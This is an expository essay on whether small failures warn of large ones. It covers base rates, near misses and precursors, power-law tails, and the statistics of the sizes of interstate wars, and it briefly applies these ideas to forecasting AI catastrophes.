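# Do small failures give warning of large ones? Base rates of accidents and catastrophes in engineering, war and AI

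## What is a base rate of disaster, and what would it mean for small failures to give warning?

In most fields where people record harm, small accidents and minor conflicts far outnumber disasters. Wars between states are among the better documented cases. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed 95 that began between 1823 and 2003, using the Correlates of War data, a catalogue that political scientists have kept since the 1960s. About three quarters of these wars killed fewer than 26,625 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16,634,907 in battle, more than 600 times that number.

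Safety managers in factories and railways have long reasoned that anyone who watches the small events in such a record will see a disaster coming, and some people now reason this way about artificial intelligence. Whether they are right depends on what they count and on which of several different claims they are making.

### Rates and exposure

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could have happened, such as the number of flights, years of running a reactor, or test runs of a computer program. We can learn very little from a count of accidents without knowing the exposure.

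Suppose that in one year Northern airline has four accidents in 8 million flights and Southern airline has one in 200,000. Northern's base rate is 0.5 accidents per million flights and Southern's is 5, so Northern is ten times safer per flight despite having more accidents. (Southern's figure is also shaky, since it rests on a single accident that luck could easily have removed or doubled.) Accident counts can also mislead when comparing one airline across years. If Northern's accidents rise from four a year to eight while its flights rise from 8 million to 32 million, its accident rate halves even though the number of accidents doubles.

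Choosing the denominator takes judgement, and the choice can determine the conclusion. A researcher could divide the number of new wars each year by the number of pairs of states that might fight each other. If the number of states grew from 50 to 200, the number of pairs would grow from 1,225 to 19,900, and the rate would fall about sixteenfold even if the number of new wars each year stayed the same. Clauset rejects this denominator because pairs of states do not start wars independently and with equal probability, and he instead counts wars per year worldwide.

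How severe accidents are is a separate question from how often they happen. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) illustrates this with collisions at a level crossing. Their frequency depends on how often trains and road vehicles meet there, and on how often something goes wrong when they do, such as a driver trying to beat the train or the warning lights failing. Their severity depends on other things, such as the speed and weight of the train and the number of passengers. Diverting the road traffic would reduce collisions without making any driver more careful. If trains became faster and fuller, the average collision would be deadlier even though the causes of collisions hadn't changed.

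### Near misses, precursors and catastrophes

A near miss is an event that caused little or no harm but could have caused serious harm if circumstances had been slightly different. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a study for the US Department of Defense, uses much the same definition. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to a disaster, whether or not it did harm. For example, a pilot might mishear an instruction and taxi onto a runway in use, where a landing aircraft misses the plane by thirty metres. The misheard instruction is a precursor, and the narrowly avoided collision is a near miss.

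Some regulators use a numerical threshold to decide which faults count as warnings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts a fault at a reactor as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. A fault can meet this threshold without bringing the reactor close to an accident. For example, the NRC's precursors for 2024 include the failure of an electrical part that put a backup diesel generator out of action at the Susquehanna plant.

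Definitions of "precursor" vary a good deal, even within one book. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) deliberately defines precursors broadly, as all the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. An appendix, *A Note on Definitions* (2004), defines them more narrowly as "events in the accident chain" and describes a near miss as a chain that lacked only one further event. A chapter of the book, *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), concludes that every serious event has probably had a precursor, in some sense of the word.

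That answer is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from precursors. If the word is defined loosely enough, small failures come before every disaster by definition, and it is uninformative to say that they do. Hindsight makes this worse. The National Academy of Engineering lists disasters after which people found missed signals, including the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It also cautions that, after an accident, people tend to believe that earlier observers should have thought it highly likely.

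A fair test therefore has to start from the small events and follow them forwards. Suppose that a leaking valve came before every one of ten explosions at chemical plants, and that there were 10,000 such leaks in all. Then the chance that a given leak ends in an explosion is about one in a thousand. That is much lower than "a leak preceded every explosion" suggests, though it may still be well worth acting on if the chance at a plant without leaks is one in a million.

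The word "catastrophe", like "near miss", is loosely defined. It means an event at the extreme upper end of the sizes that people have recorded, or think possible, in a given field, so the threshold varies by field. As *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* explains, the Correlates of War project counts a conflict as an interstate war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. Threats, shows of force and clashes below that threshold still count as militarized disputes. A factory inspector would call an explosion that killed 200 people a catastrophe, but a border clash that killed 200 soldiers would be too small to count as an interstate war.

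### Four claims that people run together

The statement that small failures give warning of large ones can mean any of four things. The frequency claim is that small events are more common than large ones. The common-cause claim is that small and large events have the same causes, so that reducing one reduces the other. The warning claim is that small events come before large ones and carry information about them. The learning claim is that people use this information in time to prevent the large event. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false.

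Suppose workers at a fish-canning factory cut their fingers 400 times over ten years, and in the tenth year the boiler explodes and kills twelve people. The frequency claim is true, since there are 400 cuts and one explosion. The common-cause claim is false. The workers cut themselves on slicing machines that have no guards, while the boiler explodes because its pressure-relief valve has corroded. If the owner had fitted guards in the first year, the cuts would have stopped, but the boiler would still have exploded on the same day.

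Wright cites unpublished work by the safety researcher Andrew Hale at a Dutch chemical plant, where almost all the injuries that kept people off work happened during activities such as walking around the site or using the stairs. A manager there could have made the stairs much safer without making a chemical release any less likely.

Wright spends much of her thesis criticizing safety researchers for confusing the frequency claim with the common-cause claim. Some saw a steady ratio of minor to major accidents, like the 300 harmless accidents for each disabling injury that the insurance man H. W. Heinrich estimated in 1931, and took it as proof of shared causes. Others found that the ratio did not hold in their data and took that as disproof. Wright replies that counting outcomes cannot show what caused them, so researchers have to compare the causes themselves.

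She did this for 240 incidents at one British railway company, sorted into near misses, damage, and injuries or deaths. Of the 21 kinds of causal factor in her scheme, only three (knowledge-based errors, training and procedures) differed significantly in frequency between the levels of severity. Wright calls this qualified support for common causes. A sample of 240 incidents could miss real differences, and these all came from one company. Still, the result is plausible for railways. A driver who passes a red signal where no other train can cross does no harm, but the same lapse, perhaps for the same reason, can kill people at a junction.

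In a second version of the factory, the loose blades and the corroded valve both result from the owner underfunding maintenance. The common-cause claim is now true, because restoring the budget would reduce both cuts and explosions. The warning claim can still fail, because a shared cause doesn't guarantee that the small effects come first. The boiler may explode in the second month, before the cuts have risen enough for anyone to notice.

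In another version of the example, the relief valve sticks three times in one year. Each time, the pressure climbs past the limit, and a stoker frees the valve with a hammer and writes the event in the log. The warning claim is true here, because these near misses are on the exact path to an explosion and come before it, and an engineer who read the log would rate an explosion as far more likely than before. But the learning claim is false, because nobody reads the log, and the fourth time the valve stays shut.

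The warning claim is harder to test on real records when people act on warnings. Suppose an engineer had read the log after the first entry and replaced the valve. The factory's history would then contain one stuck valve and no explosion. In a field where people learn well, many warnings will look like false alarms in the statistics, because the disasters that would have confirmed them never happened.

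### Heavy tails, power laws and chance arrivals

How much small events can reveal about a large one also depends on how widely sizes vary. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. For the populations of American towns and cities, it gives a ratio of largest to smallest of at least 150,000. Town sizes have a heavy tail, which means that very large values are much more likely than they would be under a bell curve. Visiting fifty small towns therefore gives no idea of the size of New York, even though measuring fifty men gives a fair idea of how tall men get.

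A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which multiplying the size by a given factor always divides the frequency by a fixed amount, whatever the starting size. For example, if events of size 10 or more are one-fifth as common as events of size 1 or more, then events of size 1,000 or more are one-fifth as common as events of size 100 or more.

Clauset illustrates this by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would then be 17 centimetres tall, while 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who passed these people in random order would see many tiny ones and grow confident about the average, then meet a giant who showed that their estimate was wrong. When the sizes of events follow a power law like this, a long run of small events is weak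 evidence that large ones do not occur.

Where a power law holds, one mathematical curve describes both the small events and the catastrophic ones. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* concludes from this that rare catastrophic wars are not fundamentally different, statistically, from common lesser ones. This is a precise form of the frequency claim. The common-cause claim needs separate evidence, even though people can easily infer it from the frequency claim. According to Newman, the conventional view is that many different mechanisms produce power laws, so a researcher cannot identify the mechanism from the curve alone.

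Timing matters as well as size. In a Poisson process, events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Visits to a website by people who do not know each other are roughly like this. Three may come in one second and none in the next ten, and neither the cluster nor the gap helps the owner predict the next visit. In *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002), Brian Hayes gives web traffic as an example, along with the older and famous case of cavalrymen killed by horse kicks, and describes how well the outbreaks of wars fit the same pattern.

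If disasters arrive in this way, and the size of each is independent of the last, then small events cannot serve as an alarm. A minor war this year would not change the chance of a great war next year. Small events could still help estimate the base rate. With enough of them, and good reason to trust the distribution of sizes, a forecaster could estimate how many large events to expect in a century without knowing in which decades they would occur. Hayes compares wars to hurricanes and earthquakes in this respect. People use "warning" to mean either an alarm or this kind of long-run estimate, and evidence that small events help with the estimate is not evidence that they work as an alarm.

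### When there is no disaster on record

These distinctions matter most for a technology that has not yet had a catastrophe, because forecasters have only small events to reason from. The National Academy of Engineering says near misses are valuable partly because they let an organisation that has never had a major accident see fragments of what one would involve. It adds that in new or immature technologies it may be impossible to define precisely which events people should report as precursors. A nuclear engineer, by contrast, can calculate how much a broken generator adds to the chance of core damage because others have already worked out which sequences of events damage a core.

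Artificial intelligence is a technology of this kind. A record of no catastrophes is weak evidence of safety unless the technology has been used a great deal. An aircraft with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on each flight would still have about a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000 flights without a crash. Forecasters who use smaller AI failures instead have to assume either that the sizes of failures follow a pattern that also holds for failures larger than any yet seen, or that the small failures are steps towards a large one. They can't check either assumption against a past AI catastrophe, because there hasn't been one.

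People who debate the risks of AI often speak of a "warning shot", meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could move people to act. The term combines the warning claim with the learning claim, but here, as in the factory, one can be true without the other. An AI incident might frighten many people, and even lead to new laws, while having little to do with how a catastrophe would happen.

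## How many small events should come before a large one?

If the sizes of events in some field follow a power law, and each event's size is independent of the sizes before it, simple arithmetic gives the number of smaller events to expect before the first large one. This number depends heavily on the tail exponent a, and for wars and some natural disasters it is lower than most people would guess.

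A power law has the form

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

where P(X ≥ x) is the probability that an event has size x or more, and x_min is the smallest size at which the law holds. With a = 1, events of ten times the size are ten times rarer. With a = 2 they are a hundred times rarer, and with a = 0.53, which is Clauset's estimate for battle deaths in interstate wars, they are only about 3.4 times rarer. A smaller a therefore means a heavier tail. (Many papers instead report the exponent of the density curve, α, which is a + 1.)

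### Counting the smaller events

Call an accident notable if its size is at least s, and large if its size is at least b. Dividing the two probabilities gives the share of notable accidents that are also large, which is (b/s)^(−a). Since the sizes are independent, each notable accident is like a roll of a die that comes up "large" with that probability. A six-sided die shows an average of five other numbers before its first six, which is one less than the reciprocal of 1/6. In the same way, the mean number of notable accidents before the first large one is

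(b/s)^a − 1

| Smaller events counted | a = 0.53 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of the large size | 2.4 | 9 | 99 |
| At least a hundredth | 10.5 | 99 | 9,999 |
| At least a thousandth | 38 | 999 | 999,999 |

If "large" means at least 1,000 deaths, then with a = 2 an average of 99 accidents with 100 to 999 deaths would come before the first large one. With a = 0.53 the average would be between two and three. A few long runs pull that average up, and about half the time there would be at most one such accident before the first large one.

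There may also be no accident that kills 100 or more people before the first one that kills 1,000 or more. The probability of this is 10^(−a), which is about 30% for a = 0.53, 10% for a = 1 and 1% for a = 2.

The same formula applies when an accident sets a new record. If the worst accident so far killed 200 people, the probability that the next one to exceed it kills at least 2,000 is again 10^(−a), regardless of how bad the old record was or how long it stood. With a = 0.53, about 30% of new records would be at least ten times the old one.

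An exponential distribution behaves very differently. Suppose accident sizes follow one with a mean of ten deaths. Then, on average, about 8,100 accidents with ten or more deaths would come before the first with 100 or more. For a tenfold step from 20 deaths to 200, the number rises to about 66 million. A new record would exceed the old one by only ten deaths on average, however high the old one was, so people in such a field would almost never see an accident far larger than any before it.

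So a heavier tail makes an intermediate warning less likely. It produces more intermediate events, but it increases the number of large events by a larger factor, so the first large one comes sooner. In a field with ten events a year, an event 1,000 times the minimum size would take 100,000 years to arrive on average if a = 2, but only about four years if a = 0.53, which leaves little time for smaller events to accumulate.

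### Where most of the harm lies

The exponent a also determines whether small or large events cause more deaths in total. If events are sorted into bands by size (1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100, and so on), each band contains 10^(−a) times as many events as the band below it. Those events are ten times as deadly, so the band's total deaths are 10^(1−a) times as high. With a = 2, each band has a tenth as many deaths as the one below. With a = 1, every band has the same number, and with a = 0.53, each has about three times as many as the one below. If no event could kill more than 10,000 people, then with a = 0.53 the band from 1,000 to 10,000 would contain fewer than 2% of events but about two thirds of the deaths.

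Newman shows that without such a cap, the mean size is infinite whenever a is 1 or less, so the average of any real set of events is a poor guide to the next set. The largest event in a record of n events also tends to grow roughly in proportion to n^(1/a). Collecting ten times as many events would raise the typical maximum about threefold if a = 2 and about 77-fold if a = 0.53, even if the world had not become more dangerous.

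In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) collects exponents that other researchers had estimated from death tolls. They are 1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks, 1.35 for floods, 0.58 for hurricanes, 0.41 for earthquakes and wars, and 0.26 for whooping cough and measles. Where the exponent is below 1, he argues, anyone willing to spend money on small events should be willing to spend far more on the very largest, which would kill a large fraction of humanity.

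Hanson acknowledges that researchers know the exponents only within the range of sizes on record. He treats the pure power law as a reference case, since the real frequency of huge disasters could be higher or lower. The world's population also limits the number of deaths, and the result depends heavily on how the curve behaves near that limit. Hanson extends a curve based on war deaths in two ways. If people differ little in their ability to survive, the chance of an event that kills everyone is about one in a thousand per year. If they differ a great deal, it is less than one in three million. Both figures start from the same data, so the 3,000-fold gap between them comes entirely from assumptions about events nobody has seen.

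Hanson also points out that large wars and plagues often grow out of small events that go wrong, so the best way to prevent the large ones may be to deal with the small ones. That would be a reason to pay attention to small events even where they cause little of the total harm. For other disasters, people can learn the wrong lesson from small events. People in a tall building with a small fire should usually stay put until someone tells them to move, but Hanson notes that this was bad advice at the World Trade Center.

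### How far a small sample can be stretched

Forecasters are most interested in the event sizes for which they have no data. Suppose a field has recorded 100 events of size 1 or more over fifty years. The expected number of events of size 1,000 or more in that record is 100 × 1,000^(−a). If a = 0.8, this is 0.40, or about one event every 125 years. If a = 1.2, it is 0.025, or about one every 2,000 years.

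A hundred events are too few to tell these exponents apart. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard error of the exponent a as roughly a divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 events and an estimate of 1, the standard error is 0.1, and the 95% range runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. Narrowing that range to a tenth of its width would take 10,000 events, and few fields have recorded that many serious accidents.

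Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes that the sizes follow a power law. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Clauset and colleagues use a lognormal in their tests that would be hard to distinguish from a power law in a modest sample. Of its events above a threshold of 15, about 8% exceed 150, the same share as under a power law with a = 1.09. But under the power law one event in 1,900 exceeds 15,000, compared with only one in 72,000 under the lognormal.

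The choice of curve also affects how likely a warning is. Under this power law, a new record has an 8% chance of being at least ten times the old one, however large the old one was. Under the lognormal, the chance is 8% when the old record is 15, but 2.5% when it is 150 and 0.7% when it is 1,500. If the lognormal is right, the largest disasters are more likely to follow one of fairly similar size.

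### Testing for a power law

Researchers long looked for power laws by eye. A power law gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so they fitted a line to the graph and took its slope as the exponent. Clauset and colleagues show that this is unreliable. They drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight on such a graph. They also generated 10,000 values from a power law with a = 1.5 and fitted a line to a simple histogram of them. The slope implied a = 0.39, with a stated error of only 0.05. An analyst who trusted this estimate would conclude that the largest events cause most of the harm, when the smaller ones do.

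Their alternative has three steps. First, the researcher estimates x_min and a. For any candidate x_min, the best estimate of a is 1 divided by the average of ln(x/x_min) over all events above x_min, and the researcher picks the x_min for which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. Second, the researcher tests whether the fit is good enough by generating thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fitting a new power law to each, and counting how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data lie from theirs. If 10% or fewer do, the researcher rejects the power law. Third, the researcher compares how probable the data are under the power law and under rivals such as the lognormal, the exponential, and a power law with a cutoff beyond which frequencies fall off exponentially.

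Clauset and colleagues ran these tests on 24 data sets that people had claimed followed power laws. They could reject the power law for seven, including Californian earthquakes and American forest fires. Of the other 17, they found the power law convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, where it fitted very well and no rival was plausible. The sizes of wars and terrorist attacks fit both a power law and a lognormal. For electrical blackouts, with just 59 events above the threshold, they could not rule out even an exponential.

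Passing the test is weak evidence when the sample is small, because in their simulations, samples of 100 or fewer observations from lognormal and exponential distributions usually passed too.

In a 2012 article in *Science* criticizing the wider literature, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued that most reported power laws rest on insufficient data, and that the overwhelming majority of those Clauset and colleagues examined had failed. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Rah Power Laws*, that only three of the same data sets had less than moderate support. By the ratings in the original paper, one data set gives good support to a power law, ten give moderate support, ten support one only with a cutoff, and three give none. Stumpf and Porter's "overwhelming majority" is hard to reconcile with the 17 of 24 data sets that passed, unless a power law counts as failing whenever a rival fits as well.

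For catastrophes, though, the cutoff matters more than the score, because it removes the events that people fear. Hanson had read the exponent for solar flares, 0.79, as a new reason to worry about them, but flares are among the ten that need a cutoff. Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the paper, objected that the cutoff rules out the mega-events, and Hanson accepted that this reduces worst-case fears. This is less reassuring about wars and terrorist attacks, where the tests found no significant advantage for a cutoff. The curve for smaller disasters could also underestimate how common the largest ones are, if those are outliers.

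Stumpf and Porter also complained that a power law that fits the data well rarely comes with a known mechanism. They pointed out that adding up many heavy-tailed quantities of almost any kind produces a power-law tail. This is another reason not to infer from the curve alone that small and large events share causes.

### When the count is zero

A forecaster can also ignore the sizes of past events and use only the fact that no catastrophe has happened. If each trial has probability p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a catastrophe, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations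 without a death can rule out only risks above about 1%. Ruling out a risk above one in a million would take about three million operations without a death.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a catastrophe if one had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A missed disaster is unlikely in surgery or aviation, but quite possible where harm is delayed or hard to trace to its source.

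People sometimes mistake the upper limit for an estimate. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule even to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the result can exaggerate how common these effects are. If a company tested a drug on 3,000 patients without seeing a certain side effect, the rule gives a frequency of up to one in 1,000, even if the effect later affects one user in a million.

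*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that forecasters should be candid rather than conservative, and should start from a prior (what they believed before seeing the trials) that uses everything they know. Using a prior meant to be neutral still involves a choice, because such priors can conflict. After 300 uneventful trials, two standard ones give average risks of about 1 in 300 and 1 in 600.

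Small events can help estimate the rate of disasters in a field that hasn't had one. After 100 small events and no disaster, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of three disasters per 100 small events. If sizes follow a power law with a = 1, and the law still holds for disasters at least 1,000 times the minimum size, the expected number is 0.1 per 100 small events, thirty times lower than that limit.

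None of this helps predict when a disaster will happen if events arrive in a Poisson process and their sizes are independent. In a field that averages 20 small events a year, with a = 1, the chance of a disaster 1,000 times the minimum size is about 2% each year. That chance is the same after a year with 28 small events or after fifty years without a disaster. If a disaster followed the year with 28, many people would see that year as a warning, although chance alone produces 28 or more events in about one year in twenty.

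## How are the sizes of wars and terrorist attacks distributed?

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, contributed more than anyone else to the statistical study of war. In the 1940s he claimed that the sizes of wars between states follow a power law and that the outbreaks of these wars follow a Poisson process.

Richardson collected "deadly quarrels" of every size, including murders, and found that he needed two exponents to describe the distribution of sizes. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) reports values equivalent to a tail exponent a of about 1.4 for quarrels with up to about 1,000 deaths and 0.5 for larger ones. Extrapolating from the smaller quarrels would suggest that one in 400,000 quarrels with at least 1,000 deaths reaches ten million deaths, whereas the exponent for larger quarrels gives one in 100.

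### Testing Richardson's claims

Clauset tested both claims on the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, a record nearly 60 years longer than Richardson's. A power law with a = 0.53 ± 0.07 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. It passes the goodness-of-fit test, with a p-value of 0.78 against the usual cutoff of 0.1. Below 7,061 deaths, the distribution departs slightly from the power law, which may mean that smaller wars arise somewhat differently.

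A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the longest gap was 18 years. These gaps fit a Poisson process, though less closely (p = 0.13).

Clauset left out civil wars because they have different causes and fewer of them grow very large. Including them would have roughly quadrupled his sample. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), which traces the largest wars to escalation in the fighting, gives a median of 684 battle deaths for civil wars since 1946 and 7,900 for interstate wars since 1823. Part of this gap arises because the civil war data include conflicts with far fewer than 1,000 deaths, the minimum for the interstate list.

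Clauset then tested whether the real history of war would look unusual if nothing had changed since 1823. He kept the 95 starting years, gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, and repeated this many times. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter by size. In the real record, ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, which he calls the "great violence", and only five began between 1940 and 2003, which historians call the "long peace". About 11% of the simulated histories had a stretch at least as violent as the great violence, and 62% had one at least as peaceful as the long peace.

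The 62% figure covers a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, but the debate is about the years after the Second World War. The record has 24 large wars. At that average rate, a Poisson process has about a 15% chance of producing five or fewer in a 64-year period chosen in advance. That is much lower than 62%, but still too high to rule out luck. The 15% may also be too low, because people only started discussing this period after noticing how quiet it was.

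Large wars have been less frequent since 1940 than before, but much of the difference comes from the "great violence" of 1914 to 1939. Between 1823 and 1913 there was about one large war every ten years, which is not very different from one every 12.8 years since 1940.

If the process is constant, there is a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. This figure is sensitive to the exponent a. If the rate of wars above 7,061 deaths is held fixed, the chance rises to roughly 55% when a is one standard error lower (0.46) and falls to roughly 23% when a is one standard error higher (0.60).

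Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last before it counted as evidence of a change. If large wars kept arriving every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years beyond 2003. Even with no large wars, it would take only a few decades less. His test could therefore easily miss a real improvement, and he says it rules out only a dramatic one. He has no explanation for how the rate could have stayed constant while population, trade, weapons and the number of states changed so much, but he suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

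### Counting deaths per head

The best-known case for a decline is *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over the centuries. His argument allows for a heavy tail. He calls a war with 100 million deaths "extremely unlikely" but "not astronomically unlikely" (quoted by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel in *After the Hemoclysm*). However, he measures wars relative to the world's population, which has grown so fast that this choice can determine whether the data show a decline.

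Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, tested for a decline in war sizes among 570 interstate and civil wars from 1816 to 2007, using both raw battle deaths and battle deaths divided by world population. For each possible turning point, he estimated the probability that the share of wars above a given size was lower after it than before, then averaged that probability over sizes. For turning points after the Second World War, the average peaked at 37% with raw deaths. With deaths divided by world population, it passed 66%, his threshold for a likely decline, and 1947 became the most likely turning point.

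Clauset objects that dividing deaths by world population assumes that everyone contributes equally to every war, which would imply that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. Spagat and colleagues defend the practice by comparing it to homicide rates. In 2018 India had more than twelve times as many homicides as El Salvador, but its rate was less than a sixteenth as high, and both the count and the rate are useful.

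Deaths per head is the better measure for estimating a person's own chance of dying in a war, but raw deaths is better for estimating how often a war will kill ten million people, since a larger population does not reduce that number.

Richardson had noticed the same ambiguity. The number of wars in his data fell slightly between 1820 and 1949, while a theory that assumed people stayed equally warlike predicted a rise as the population grew. He thought this suggested, but did not prove, that humanity had become less warlike.

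### Looking for a turning point

Another approach is to search for the date that best divides the record into two parts with different distributions. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, did this with raw battle deaths from the same 95 interstate wars. They modelled the whole range of sizes, whereas others had looked only at the extreme tail. They found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950, when the Korean War began.

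The date of the break is uncertain. An earlier version of the analysis gave 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to make the estimate more precise by adding data on how often words such as "anti-war" appear in books, an idea from Pinker. The added data help only if the vocabulary and the battle deaths changed at the same time, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

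Fagan and colleagues allowed for any number of turning points. They first tested existing methods on artificial power-law data with a single change in the exponent, and most methods failed to find exactly one change, let alone locate it. In the real data, the combination of methods that worked best found changes around 1910 and 1950, whether or not they adjusted for population, and possible changes in the 1830s and in 1994. On this reading, the world wars were an unusually violent interval, and the peace that followed may not be unprecedented.

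### The case for no change

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a conclusion similar to Clauset's. As Spagat and colleagues describe it, he fitted one power law to wars from 1816 to the end of the Second World War and another to later wars, and could not reject the hypothesis that the two had the same exponent. This is limited evidence, because the exponent describes how large wars are once they begin and could stay the same even if wars became half as frequent. The samples are also so small that the test could miss a large difference between the exponents.

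Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record of 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They counted civilians as well as soldiers, and included some mass killings by dictatorships. Their estimate for conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths corresponds to a tail exponent a of about 0.67. Many ancient death tolls are little more than guesses, but the exponent stayed below 1 in over 99% of trials in which they randomly deleted up to a tenth of these conflicts.

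Such an exponent implies an infinite mean, so Cirillo and Taleb capped the deaths in a war at the world's population and calculated the mean of the fitted curve under that cap. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, this mean was about twice the average in the historical record. An average of past wars is probably too low because it leaves out wars that are possible but so rare that none has happened yet.

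They also found no trend since 1500 in how often large conflicts began. Conflicts with at least five million deaths came every 93 years on average, so they argue that sixty years without one is very little evidence of a change. A Poisson process with that average would produce such a gap about 52% of the time. Scaling past deaths to today's population cuts the average wait to 35 years and the chance of the gap to about 18%. That makes the gap more surprising, but it still isn't strong evidence of a change.

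Cirillo and Taleb say in their abstract that their results are "at variance" with the long peace. In the body of the paper they say, more cautiously, that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change. Spagat and Pinker replied in the magazine *Significance* that researchers should compare the periods immediately before and after 1945 before concluding that violence hasn't changed. Spagat and colleagues add that other researchers cannot check the data, because Cirillo and Taleb have not published them.

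### Why the answers differ

One reason is the choice of list of wars. For the years before the League of Nations, the Correlates of War project counts a war as interstate only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. Spagat and colleagues point out that its list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also excludes the American Civil War, and it starts too late to include the Napoleonic Wars. Spagat and colleagues prefer Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, each with roughly 500 or more battlefield deaths, whether or not the two sides were states.

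Switching from the Correlates of War interstate data to Project Mars makes the nineteenth century look much more violent. Its number of new wars per year rises from about half the figure for the period since 1950 to nearly twice that figure.

Spagat and colleagues calculated from Project Mars data that about 82 wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011 if the average rate from 1800 to 1950 had continued. The actual number was 49. If wars followed a Poisson process at the earlier rate, the probability of 49 or fewer would be less than 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, the expected number was about 40 and the actual number was 28. The probability of 28 or fewer by chance is about 3%.

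The evidence for a slowdown in raw numbers weakens for wars with more than about 8,000 deaths. Spagat and colleagues attribute this to small samples, and show that even for wars above the median size, their test would miss a 30% slowdown more than half the time. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence of decline is still strongest for smaller wars, which matter least for forecasting catastrophes. Only 14 wars in the database killed more than 100,000 soldiers. Three began before 1900, seven between 1900 and 1950, and four after 1950, so they were more common per year after 1950 than in the nineteenth century.

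| Analysis | Wars | Measure of size | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 interstate, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | Real history with simulated histories in which nothing changes | No detectable change |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 interstate, same source | Battle deaths | Sizes before and after the best-fitting date | Change, probably in 1950 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015 | All deaths, raw and scaled to population | Timing of large conflicts since 1500 with a constant rate | No trend |
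| van Weezel | 570 interstate and civil, 1816–2007 | Battle deaths, raw and per head | Share of larger wars before and after each date | Likely decline per head only |
| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional, 1800–2011 | Soldiers killed in action, raw and per head | Number of wars before and after 1950 | Fewer wars, but unclear for the largest in raw deaths |

Clauset disagrees with Nygård and colleagues, although both use the same wars and the same measure of size. Clauset assumes that nothing changed and tests whether the data can reject that assumption, which they hardly could with so few large wars. Nygård and colleagues look for the split that best fits wars of all sizes, so they can detect a shift among medium-sized wars that a test of the largest would miss. There may well have been a moderate improvement around 1950 that is too small for Clauset's test to detect.

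The choice of which deaths to count can matter even more. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed perhaps 20 million people, many through famine and disease, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 killed in action. One of the worst wars in history by total deaths therefore ranks far below the First World War by battle deaths. Better military medicine also reduces battle deaths without making wars rarer. Spagat and colleagues accept this, but regard the lives saved as part of the decline.

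None of these disputes is about whether the tail is heavy, and settling them would change the forecast less than one might expect. If the 40% fall in new wars in Project Mars applied equally to the very largest wars, Clauset's estimate of the chance per century of a war on the scale of the Second World War would drop from 43% to about 29%.

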